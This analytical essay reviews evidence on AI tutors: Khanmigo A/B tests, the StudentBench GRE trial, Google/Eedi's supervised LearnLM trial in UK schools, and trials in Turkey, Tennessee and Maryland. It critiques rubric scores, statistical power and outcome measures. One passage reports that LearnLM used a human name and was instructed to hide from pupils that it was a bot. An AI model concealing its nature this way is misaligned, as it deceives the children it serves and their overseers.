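Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schoolchildren, has enough users for its developers to test small changes by random assignment. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that mostly assigned conversations at random to the old or new version, so one student could use both.

One LLM judge checks whether Khanmigo gives away the final answer before the student submits an attempt. Another uses the ICAP framework to rate the student's cognitive engagement. The main measure of performance in exercises is next-item correctness, the share of students who solve the next problem they attempt without Khanmigo's help, in the same exercise and session. The table shows the statistically significant changes Udeshi and colleagues report, plus one they list as significant although its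 margin of error includes zero. A dash means they report no significant change.

| Change to Khanmigo | Giving away answers | Cognitive engagement | Next-item correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model for the tutor's replies | −96.7% | – | – |
| Less guidance from the component that checks mathematics | −85.5% | −18.1% | – |
| Information on the student's mastery of the skill | −55.2% | – | – |
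| Review of weak prerequisite skills, with a worked example | – | – | +2.7% ± 2.5 |
| Summary of the student's recent attempts | – | – | +3.4% ± 3.8 |
| Newer model for the component that checks mathematics | – | +19.3% | +3.4% ± 3.4 |

In the first three experiments, Khanmigo gave away far fewer answers, but students' performance on the next problem did not change significantly. Giving away answers could still be harmful. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier data, Khanmigo revealed the final answer in about 15 percent of longer conversations. If revealing the answer lowered a student's chance of solving the next problem by 10 percentage points, stopping it entirely would raise the average success rate by only 1.5 points, too little for experiments with these margins of error to detect reliably.

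Cognitive engagement was also inconsistently related to performance. Weatherholtz and colleagues compared conversations by the same students, who were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to solve the next problem after working actively with the tutor than after passively following it. The advantage was about 10 points when students explained their reasoning or asked targeted questions, but fewer than 1 percent of conversations included either. Students may also engage more on days when they are more alert, and they used Khanmigo on about two-thirds of the next problems. Engagement and performance rose together in only one of the experiments, when the component that checks mathematics got a newer model. In another, engagement fell by 18.1 percent with no significant change in performance.

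The prerequisite experiment is the most interesting for rubric designers. When a student asked for help multiplying two-digit numbers, the new version of the tutor first gave a fully worked example, while the old version started by asking for 30 times 40. Rubric items that reward a tutor for asking questions and holding back would tend to favour the old version, but students did slightly better on the next problem with the new one.

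All three gains in next-item correctness are close to their margins of error. Udeshi and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments in five months. Khan Academy, the non-profit that runs Khanmigo, adopts a change when the estimated chance of an improvement exceeds 95 percent and no other important measure gets worse. If none of 40 changes had any effect, about two would pass the 95 percent threshold on a given measure by luck.

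Next-item correctness also leaves out students who ask Khanmigo for help again, and random assignment doesn't fix this. Suppose 60 strong students each have an 80 percent chance of solving the next problem and 40 weak students each have a 40 percent chance, for an average of 64 percent. If half the weak students need help again after using a new version, they are left out and the average rises to 70 percent, even though nobody has learned more.

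Two observations by Udeshi and colleagues are relevant to the Berkeley results. First, the main measures in their Khanmigo study improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which they attribute to more motivated students using Khanmigo when no teacher required it. A change in which students use a tutor can therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the tutor, and the Berkeley comparison did not rule this out. Second, after an update stopped Khanmigo from giving away answers, students soon found new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappeared.

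## Expert ratings against learning gains: the StudentBench experiment

The Berkeley and Khanmigo studies followed students only as far as their next edit or problem. StudentBench, an experiment from September 2026, gave students a full test without help after an hour of tutoring. The researchers also had experts rate the AI tutors' lesson plans and used a program to look for signs of good teaching in the conversations, so the tutors' quality scores can be compared with their students' learning gains.

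### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

The GRE is an admissions test for graduate schools. The researchers recruited 2,383 adults, with a median age of 21, through the student careers platform Handshake, whose AI division funded the work. Participants received $50 regardless of their score. Each took a pre-test in quantitative or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor or in a control group, and then took a post-test. A few did both sections on separate occasions.

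Former GRE question writers and experienced tutors wrote two 27-question versions of each test. They matched every question in one version with a question of the same difficulty, format and subtopic in the other. Roughly half the participants took each version first.

Each AI tutor first read the student's graded pre-test, divided the hour among the concepts the student most needed, and wrote practice problems for each concept. It then taught the concepts in a chat and never saw the post-test. Each section had 13 AI tutors based on 12 models, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran at two reasoning settings. The two sections used different versions of Claude Sonnet, so only 12 tutors taught both.

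The human tutors had written GRE questions for the testing companies ETS or Kaplan, or had at least five years of GRE tutoring experience. They taught over video calls. The control group reviewed their graded pre-tests and watched assigned videos.

| Extra gain over the control group | Sessions | Quantitative | Verbal | Combined (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | 2,139 | 6.86 points | 5.47 points | 6.15 points (4.08 to 8.21) |
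| Human tutors | 140 | 6.27 points | 7.52 points | 7.04 points (3.88 to 10.20) |

These figures are in percentage points, adjusted for students' starting scores. An extra 6.15 points is about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27, or about 0.3 SD of the pre-test scores. The control group also improved, by 7.8 points. Without a control group, the AI tutors would have appeared to produce a gain of about 14 points, but students could have made more than half of that gain by reviewing their mistakes, watching videos and taking a similar test twice.

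No group worked through practice problems alone, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an AI tutor's teaching from that of an hour's practice. It also measured gains immediately after the session, so it doesn't show how much the students remembered a month later.

The researchers left out AI sessions in which the student hardly took part, for instance by sending fewer than three messages. Such exclusions can favor a tutor that drives students away, because only students who keep participating are counted. The rule removed 3 percent of otherwise valid sessions for one tutor and 15 percent for Claude Opus 5. Restoring the excluded sessions changed Opus 5's average gain by less than 0.3 points in either section, so the rule made little difference here. This check couldn't include students who left before the post-test, because their gains were never measured.

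### What "equivalent to human tutoring" means

The researchers conclude that AI tutoring is equivalent to expert human tutoring for GRE gains. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap larger than a set margin, in this case 0.25 SD of the learning gains, or 4.09 points in either direction. Failing to find a difference wouldn't be enough to support their conclusion, since a small study misses most differences.

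After adjustment for starting scores and the order of the two test versions, AI tutors were an estimated 0.58 points behind human tutors, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. The whole interval lies inside the margin, and the statistical test was significant (p = .015).

The margin is generous, because human tutors added about 7 points and an AI tutor that added only 3 would still fall within it. The interval is more informative. It shows that the likely shortfall is at most about 2.2 points, a little under a third of what human tutors added.

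That interval, though, is based on only nine human tutors in each section, and students who share a tutor do not provide independent evidence about human tutoring. Some participants also took both sections, which linked the groups further. The 140 human sessions formed seven clusters, one of which contained 102 sessions. The test had only 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, roughly the information about variation that two or three independent observations would give. The published interval allows for this, but the approximation behind it is unreliable with so few clusters.

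The result held after leaving out the people who took both sections, which raised the degrees of freedom to 7.44. In the verbal section alone, AI tutors were 2.19 points behind, and the test did not establish equivalence (p = .085). A simpler check of the gains, without adjusting for starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either section. AI tutors probably came close to these human tutors overall, but this is less clear for verbal reasoning.

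The researchers also report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven GRE topics. This is much weaker evidence, because it compares the highest of 13 AI averages with one human average. If all 13 AI tutors were equally good, luck alone would put the highest average about 1.7 standard errors above their true average.

### Eight criteria for lesson plans

The researchers recruited 51 experts to rate the AI tutors. These experts had the same kind of GRE experience as the human tutors but were different people. For each comparison, an expert saw a student's graded pre-test and two lesson plans for that student from different AI tutors, without the tutors' names. One was usually the plan the student had followed, and the researchers had generated the other only for the comparison. The experts rated each plan from 1 to 5 and marked their preference between the two on a five-point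 scale for each of eight criteria.

| Group | Criterion | What the expert judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | Relevant concepts | Do the concepts address the student's errors? |
| Lesson planning | Grouping | Are related topics together? |
| Lesson planning | Order | Do the concepts that matter most come early? |
| Lesson planning | Time | Does the plan divide the hour sensibly? |
| Lesson planning | Test strategy | Does it help with GRE formats and time pressure? |
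| Practice problems | Alignment | Do the problems match the student's errors and level? |
| Practice problems | Difficulty | Do they suit what the student knows? |
| Practice problems | Accuracy | Are the problems, solutions and answer keys correct? |

The 2,028 reviews produced 16,224 judgments, each on a single criterion. The researchers turned them into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, as Google did, but counted a strong preference twice as heavily as a slight one. They also excluded ties, which matters less than it might have because only about 6 percent of the planning judgments and 13 percent of the practice judgments were ties.

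The criteria are unusually concrete for a pedagogy rubric. An expert can check an answer key or compare the concepts in a plan with the questions a student got wrong. But none of the criteria covers the conversation with the student, in which a tutor can make up for a mediocre plan by noticing that the student is confused, or explain an excellent plan badly.

### Six rules for conversations

To score the conversations, the researchers drew six signs of good tutoring from research on learning and wrote a program to detect them from the wording and order of messages. A tutor's score is the percentage of its sessions in which the program detects each sign, averaged over the six.

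| Rule | What the program looks for | AI tutors | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding cues | A response to the student that evaluates the answer, or picks up the student's words and adds a cue | 99–100% | 96% |
| Request for explanation | At least one question that asks for reasoning | 47–100% | 62% |
| Interactive questions | At least four messages with a question mark or an invitation to respond | 100% | 97% |
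| Early attempt | A request to try a problem in the tutor's first five messages | 59–98% | 10% |
| Long solution | A message of at least 140 words, with a solution or calculation, after the student has written something | 41–96% | 36% |
| Reasoning checks | At least two questions that check reasoning or ask about strategy | 7–69% | 63% |

Two of the rules hardly distinguish between AI tutors because nearly every session meets them; an hour-long chat with only three questions would be unusual.

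The credit for long solutions is the oddest choice. Worked examples help beginners, and the researchers cite that literature, but the rule applies even if the student is not a beginner, the solution is wrong or the student had nearly solved the problem. It also conflicts with other measures of tutoring. The educators in Google's workshops complained about walls of text, and Srinivasa and colleagues' TutorBench assesses conciseness. *TeachLM* (2025), which trains models on real tutoring sessions, reports twice as much student talk and 50 percent more dialogue turns as improvements. Students will tend to say less when a tutor writes 140 words at a time.

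Human tutors had the lowest average, 61 percent, compared with 66 percent for the lowest AI tutor and 89 percent for the highest, Opus 5. But the human tutors spoke while the AI tutors typed, and two of the rules suit typing much better. In speech, a tutor's first five turns may consist of greetings and checks that the screen is visible. A spoken explanation of 140 words takes about a minute, and a student who says "right" halfway through splits it into two turns. The software also sent messages inviting the AI tutors' students to try a problem first, which made it easier for the AI tutors to meet the rule on early attempts.

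Without those two rules, the human tutors would average about 80 percent and rank sixth out of 15, behind only the five versions of Claude. Their last place therefore reflects the rules more than the quality of their teaching, especially since they checked students' reasoning in 63 percent of sessions, more often than every AI tutor except Opus 5.

### Ratings beside gains

The table shows the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections, ordered by learning gain. The conversation scores are averages of the published percentages for the six rules.

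| Tutor (reasoning setting) | Conversation score | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 14.1 (12.0 to 16.2) |
| Opus 4.8 (off) | 86% | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 13.5 (11.1 to 15.9) |
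| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) |
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12.2 (9.8 to 14.5) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |

Opus 5 had the best conversation score but only the tenth-highest learning gain. Human tutors had a higher gain than nine of the AI tutors, despite having the lowest conversation score. Opus 5 also seems to have led the experts' rankings, since the researchers tested every other entry against it. On both lesson planning and practice problems, it differed significantly from 9 of the 12 other entries, or from 8 after an adjustment for experts who reviewed several students' plans.

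Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between conversation scores and learning gains is −0.01. The tutors' gains did not differ significantly in the researchers' overall test (p = .755).

The researchers say they did not validate the conversation rules as predictors of learning, and they do not conclude that the rules and expert ratings are irrelevant to it. They claim that their five leaderboards "clearly separate" the AI tutors, and 53 of 55 pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on at least one leaderboard. But one leaderboard measures cost and another measures how many messages students sent, so a cheap model and an expensive one would count as separated even if they taught identically.

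### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

Each AI tutor taught about 160 sessions, and the intervals in the table imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for a typical average gain. The standard error of the difference between two tutors is then

√(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7 points.

For one pair chosen in advance, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.8 points, to give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. With a strict correction for testing all 66 possible pairs, it would have to be about 7 points.

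These differences are large compared with the 6.15 points that AI tutoring as a whole added. One tutor would have to add nearly 5 points more than another before the researchers could expect to detect the difference, but the highest and lowest AI averages are only 3.9 points apart. Opus 5's tenth place is therefore uncertain. It trails the leading version of Opus 4.8 by 3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 points behind to slightly ahead.

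The p-value of .755 also makes the tutors look more alike than they were, because it includes a correction for three related tests. A rough calculation from the gains and intervals in the table gives about .26 without the correction, which is still far from significant but doesn't suggest that the tutors were unusually close together.

Research on human teachers suggests how large a difference to expect. In the MET project, students of the highest-rated and lowest-rated quarters of teachers differed by 0.075 SD, which would be about 1.5 points on these GRE tests. Detecting that difference between two AI tutors would take about 1,600 sessions per tutor, ten times as many as StudentBench had. StudentBench was therefore probably too small to detect it, though classroom effects may not carry over to AI tutors.

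The correlation of −0.01 has the same problem. If all 12 tutors were equally good, chance would spread their average gains with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 1.33. The share of variance beyond chance is (1.33² − 1.2²) / 1.33² = 0.19, so only about a fifth of the variation in average gains seems to reflect real differences between tutors. Measurement error shrinks correlations, and with a reliability of 0.19 a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22. With 12 tutors, the 95 percent interval around the observed correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with conversation scores that predict learning gains fairly well, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

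AI tutors with similar average gains could also differ in which students they taught best. In the quantitative section, the differences in gains between tutors varied significantly with the combination of topic and student's starting level (p < .001). For example, one tutor may have been better at teaching algebra to weak students and another at teaching geometry to strong ones. The researchers could not tell which tutor was better for which topic and level, because each combination of the three had only 12 to 35 students and no single comparison was significant.

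Students' behavior partly supports the expert ratings. Students could dispute the answer to a practice problem, and in the quantitative section they disputed fewer answers from the tutors that experts rated higher for accuracy (rank correlation 0.90). In the verbal section, the correlation was 0.41 and not significant. A dispute isn't proof of an error, but the quantitative result suggests that the experts could recognize a tutor that writes unreliable problems. Unreliable problems would be a good reason to avoid a tutor even if its students' average gain looked normal.

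A school that cared only about these gains would have little reason to prefer one of the 12 tutors over another, and might reasonably choose by price. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, cost about 7 cents a session, while the researchers assumed that an hour with a human tutor cost $75. Gemma and five others each passed an equivalence test against the human tutors (p = .044 for Gemma), but the researchers did not correct for running 12 such tests.

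### Telling tutors to teach better

Comparing different models tests a teaching style only indirectly, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers also gave the same models different instructions. The minimal prompts for the quantitative section left most teaching decisions to the model. The expanded prompts told the model to have students attempt a problem before receiving hints, guide them to find their own mistakes, and ask them for explanations and predictions. Google's rubric rewards much the same behavior.

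In a pilot with three models, students gained 14.3 points on average when both the planning and tutoring prompts were minimal and 8.9 when both were expanded. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose the minimal prompts for the main study. But two later groups of quantitative students gained more with expanded prompts than students had with minimal ones: 18.8 points compared with 15.3 for Opus 5, and 19.2 compared with 14.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

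None of these differences was significant after adjustment. The pilot had 326 sessions across five combinations of prompts, and the later groups took part at different times from their comparison groups. The expanded prompts also added advice on pacing, difficulty and GRE formats, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of asking students to think. Comparing prompts is still a promising way to test a rubric. A trial that randomly assigned a few thousand students to one of two prompts for the same model could show whether the behavior that raters reward also raises test scores.

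### Reply speed, messages and practice

The researchers looked for another explanation for the gains in how students spent the hour. The AI tutors' typical reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro, and students sent more messages to the faster ones (rank correlation −0.81 between reply time and messages). In the quantitative section, the researchers then traced a chain across 1,137 individual sessions, adjusting for the student's starting score, the tutor and the test version:

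- Replies that were 10 seconds slower went with 5.2 fewer student messages.
- Ten more student messages went with 0.52 more practice problems solved at the first attempt.
- Ten more such problems went with an extra gain of 5.6 points.

StudentBench suggests that speed may help explain why tutors with poor ratings still produced gains like those of human tutors, but its contribution could only be small. A tutor that replies 10 seconds faster gets 5.2 more messages, which are associated with 0.27 more solved problems, and those with 0.15 points. At that rate, even the full 29 seconds between the fastest and slowest tutors would account for less than half a point.

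Across the 12 tutors, reply time had almost no rank correlation with average gain (−0.01). GPT-5.5 Pro was the slowest to reply and received the fewest messages, about 13.5 per session, but its students had the second-highest average gain.

The link between solved problems and gains is stronger, but it may not be causal. Students who concentrate harder will solve more problems and learn more, and the pre-test captures only part of this difference. The number of solved problems also depends on the tutor's own answer key and how hard its problems are, and students could ask the tutor for help before submitting an answer.

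In the verbal section, all three links had the same direction as in the quantitative section, but none remained significant after correction for the 276 associations tested. The link between reply time and messages was only a quarter as strong, and the link between solved problems and gains was less than half as strong. Verbal students sent fewer but longer messages, totalling about as many words, so the number of messages may be a poor measure of engagement when the task is to discuss a passage. The evidence weakened further when the researchers split the hour in two to check that the steps happened in the right order. Messages in the first half of a quantitative session did not significantly predict correct practice in the second (p = .091), and in the verbal section late practice had no detectable link with gains.

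## Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities

StudentBench paid adults to spend an hour with a tutor. Other researchers have tested AI tutors on ordinary students, in some cases for months or years. Most of these trials provide more evidence about what students learned than about how well the tutors taught. The main exception is a British trial in which teachers judged every message from an AI tutor before a pupil could read it.

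### Approval as a live rating

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, describe a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 randomly chosen pupils a prewritten hint each time and put the other 74 in a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned each chat session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The same 17 people, all qualified teachers, did both the tutoring and the supervising.

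LearnLM's prompt instructed the model to ask short Socratic questions and not to give the answer. The prompt also contained the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, because Eedi links every wrong option in its multiple-choice questions to a common misconception. LearnLM therefore had much less to diagnose than most AI tutors. It drafted each message, and the supervising tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft.

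The tutors approved 76.4 percent of 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. Each approval is in effect a pass-or-fail rating of a single reply. Unlike the reviewers in Google's earlier studies, the tutors were responsible for what a real pupil received, and they soon saw how the pupil reacted.

The rating is crude in other ways too. Only one tutor judged each draft, so the trial can't show how far tutors would have agreed. Approving a draft took one click, while rewriting it took time, and 82.4 percent of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. Tutors handling several chats may have approved drafts that they would have improved if they had been less busy. The 76.4 percent figure also has no benchmark, because the tutors never judged one another's messages in the same way. If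 they would have changed a quarter of those too, LearnLM was as good as a fellow tutor by this measure.

The tutors' edits are more informative than the approval rate. Of the 926 drafts that tutors changed, they changed 44.3 percent to adjust the pace, 33.6 percent to make the message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 percent to improve the tone. About 11 percent of all drafts needed a change of pace, typically because the pupil had the answer and wanted to move on. In one case, a pupil had found the right answer and LearnLM's draft asked the pupil to explain why it was right. The tutor replaced the question with a short explanation, although an item in Google's rubric rewards questions of that kind.

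Even when the approval rate for single messages is high, many sessions can still need at least one edit. If each draft had an independent 74.4 percent chance of approval, all the drafts in an eight-draft session would have reached the pupil unedited only 9 percent of the time (0.744⁸).

Google and Eedi compared three outcomes, adjusting for pupils' earlier performance.

| Correct answers | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM minus human (95% interval) |
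|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 points (−1.7 to 5.4) |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 points (−2.5 to 3.3) |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 points (−1.4 to 12.4) |

Only the last row tests whether pupils could use what they had learned on a new topic. Google and Eedi estimate a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was more effective there, but the interval includes a small disadvantage. The row also covers only pupils who started the next unit on the same day, as they did after 70 percent of LearnLM sessions and 75 percent of human ones. If LearnLM's sessions left some slower pupils with no time for another unit, its average would be slightly too high.

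The comparison with hints is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest, because the researchers counted a chat as a hint if the pupil cancelled it before it began. The two groups are therefore no longer exactly as they were randomly assigned.

The learning results reflect the combined work of LearnLM and a teacher, because a teacher checked every draft before a pupil saw it. Without the teacher's edits, LearnLM might have driven pupils away, or the edits might have made little difference. One tutor recalled that pupils "lost complete interest in the question" when the questioning went on too long. Pupils also couldn't tell the two kinds of session apart, since LearnLM used a human name and had instructions to hide that it was a bot. They might have put less effort into a chat with a tutor they knew was an AI. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, from a research centre at Stanford, therefore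 treats the trial as evidence about AI within live human tutoring.

The approval rate also cannot be related to learning. Comparing sessions with many edits to sessions with few would be misleading, because tutors probably intervened most when a pupil was confused or frustrated. To test whether the tutors' judgment helped pupils learn, Google and Eedi could have sent a random sample of the harmless drafts that tutors objected to, unedited, and checked whether the pupils who received them did worse on the next unit.

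Another trial of AI that assists human tutors links teaching to results more closely. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Rose Wang and colleagues with Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors as they work. Students whose tutors had the tool were about four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Their tutors also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, both of which rubrics reward. But the suggestions may have helped in other ways, such as by correcting a tutor's mathematics, so the extra questions may not have caused the gain in mastery.

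### Comparing tutors with different designs

Bastani and colleagues' field experiment in Turkey compared an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, a guarded version that gave hints without the answers, and practice with no AI. Teachers helped design the hints. According to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary version solved 48 percent more practice problems than the group without AI but scored 17 percent lower on the test that followed. Students with the guarded version solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students without AI.

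Anyone using Google's rubric would surely have scored the guarded tutor higher for not giving away answers, and its students did learn more than those with the unguarded one. This is good evidence that the rubric item can help rank AI tutors, but poor evidence for using a tutor at all. On the test, students with the guarded tutor did no better than those who practised alone, and students with the unguarded tutor did worse. Rubric scores can't show this because no score marks the point at which a tutor does exactly as much good as no tutor.

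It is unclear why the expected gain did not appear. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have disengaged once they realised that the guarded tutor would not give them answers. If so, withholding answers earned the tutor a higher rating but also limited how much it could teach.

A later experiment suggests that restricting help does not always benefit students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam with a reward for doing well. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own for a while, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. If the 0.23 figure averages two tutor groups of equal size, unrestricted access raised scores by about 0.34 SD over the textbook alone, and delayed access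 by about 0.13 SD.

This doesn't contradict the Turkish result, because the restriction delayed access to the tutor without changing its responses. But "holding back" can mean several different things. A rubric item about giving away answers too quickly assesses how the tutor responds within a conversation, while a teacher who bans the tutor for the first half hour is deciding when students can use it.

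Kestin and colleagues tested a physics tutor they had built around research on teaching at Harvard. In their crossover trial, 194 undergraduates each took one lesson from the AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class with experienced instructors (Shimabukuro, 2025). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class on an immediate test. The class was a demanding comparison because Deslauriers and colleagues had found that Harvard physics students learned more from active classes than from lectures.

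The result is encouraging for carefully designed tutors, but it can't be credited to any particular teaching behaviour. Students with the AI tutor also worked alone, at home and one to one, and any of these could have helped. To separate the effect of the teaching from these factors, Kestin and colleagues would have needed a second AI tutor that covered the same physics but taught it worse. They also made sure that students used the tutor, scheduling the home sessions and supervising them over Zoom, according to The Hechinger Report.

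*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a randomised trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students and check their understanding. Over 300 college students took part while preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources without AI summaries. The other two groups used study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. OpenAI counterbalanced two variants of study mode across the subjects, so that neither variant was tied to one exam.

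Students offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group in microeconomics. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. OpenAI included everyone it had offered study mode in the comparison, whether or not they used it, which avoids counting only the keenest students.

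The 15 percent is relative to the control group's score, so it can't be compared directly with the SD effects from other trials.

OpenAI says that the results give it confidence in a "pedagogically aligned AI interaction style". However, no group in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics could have come from having any capable chatbot to ask. Such a group would have been especially useful because GPT-5 scored lower on TutorBench with study mode than without it. The two variants could also have shown whether students learn more from a tutor that experts rate higher. OpenAI reports that each variant did better than the control group in microeconomics, but not which one experts would have rated higher or whether its students learned more.

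### Khanmigo in 18 middle schools

Oreopoulos and Low followed students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set to coach students with hints and questions and to withhold answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 schools included other practice software.

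Students in the chosen grades scored about 0.06 SD higher per school year on the district's mathematics test (p < 0.10). The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, though the difference could be due to chance. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers the larger figure of 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low obtained it by dividing the second-year effect by 61 percent, the share of their time that students spent in remedial sessions. This method is reasonable if students stopped benefiting as soon as they left the sessions, but the figure is too high if some of the benefit lasted.

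Both figures measure the combined effect of Khanmigo and a new set of exercises matched to students' level, because the same students got both. The effect per hour of practice was 0.0072 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that made best use of it, so ordinary practice could account for the whole result. Among students with access, those who mastered more exercises improved more, but after controlling for mastery, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not. Students chose how much to chat, so this comparison is only suggestive.

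Limited use may explain why the tutor contributed so little. According to records from the second year, 96 percent of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Students' messages were mostly short.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
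| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and other minimal replies | 12.6% |
| Jokes, chat and other off-task messages | 9.3% |

The large share of bare answers is hard to interpret. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a student who types "6 x 8" may be making little effort, or may be answering a Socratic tutor's question. A reviewer reading such a transcript will see Khanmigo ask one good question after another and could rate it highly for active learning.

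A larger problem is that reviewers can only rate conversations that took place. Students made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions but wrote to Khanmigo in only 9,362 of them. A reviewer who read every transcript would still miss the other 47,000 sessions, in which students received no teaching from Khanmigo. Conversation-level rubric scores can describe how well the tutor teaches students who ask for help, but not how many students ask.

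### Lower grades at Maryland

A larger university trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to add an AI assistant to their course websites (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*), while the other 15 taught as usual. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and could draw on the course materials.

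In courses where Liu and colleagues could compare sections, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimate was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support (p < 0.10). Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD in the within-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

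These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, cites the original paper's figures that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had just one session. If the whole loss had fallen on the users, their grades would have dropped by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student below the first percentile. Bartanen concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone.

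His arithmetic is consistent with a real effect, which could still have occurred without students using the assistant much. Instructors might have changed their courses once they had it, or students might have taken its presence as permission to use other chatbots. Liu and colleagues themselves caution that readers must consider the wider AI environment. But the usage figures rule out the simplest explanation, that students spent the term learning from a bad tutor.

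Chance differences between instructors could also explain the difference in grades. Students' grades depend on who marks them, so in some respects the sample is 30 instructors rather than 2,379 students. If the standard deviation of instructors' average grades is 0.4 times that of students' grades, then with 15 instructors in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/15), or about 0.15 SD. Matching instructors by course should reduce this error, but comparing only sections of the same course leaves fewer instructors. Grades could also differ without any difference in learning, which a common exam with outside markers would have revealed.

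The trial provides even less evidence about good teaching. By default, the assistant gave direct answers, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues say that their findings apply to the assistant as instructors set it up, and do not establish what effect a tutor with more scaffolding would have. An expert using a pedagogy rubric would probably have rated many of the assistant's replies poorly, but students used it too little for the quality of its replies to explain a drop of 0.37 SD.

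### How low use cancels good teaching

The benefit of a tutor depends on both how much students learn when they use it and how often they use it. If the benefit is proportional to use,

average effect = share of opportunities used × effect if students used every opportunity.

Suppose a tutor would raise achievement by 0.30 SD in a year if students consulted it after every mistake. If they consult it after 17 percent of mistakes, as the median student in Tennessee did, the effect is 0.05 SD. At the same rate of use, a much better tutor, with a full effect of 0.40 SD, would raise achievement by 0.07 SD. The better teaching would add less than 0.02 SD for the average student, while getting students to consult the original tutor twice as often would add 0.05 SD.

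Oreopoulos and Low's estimate for a school year has a standard error of about 0.035 SD, so an effect would have to be about 0.10 SD for them to have a good chance of detecting it. A trial of this size could not show which of two tutors teaches better, even if their rubric scores were very different.

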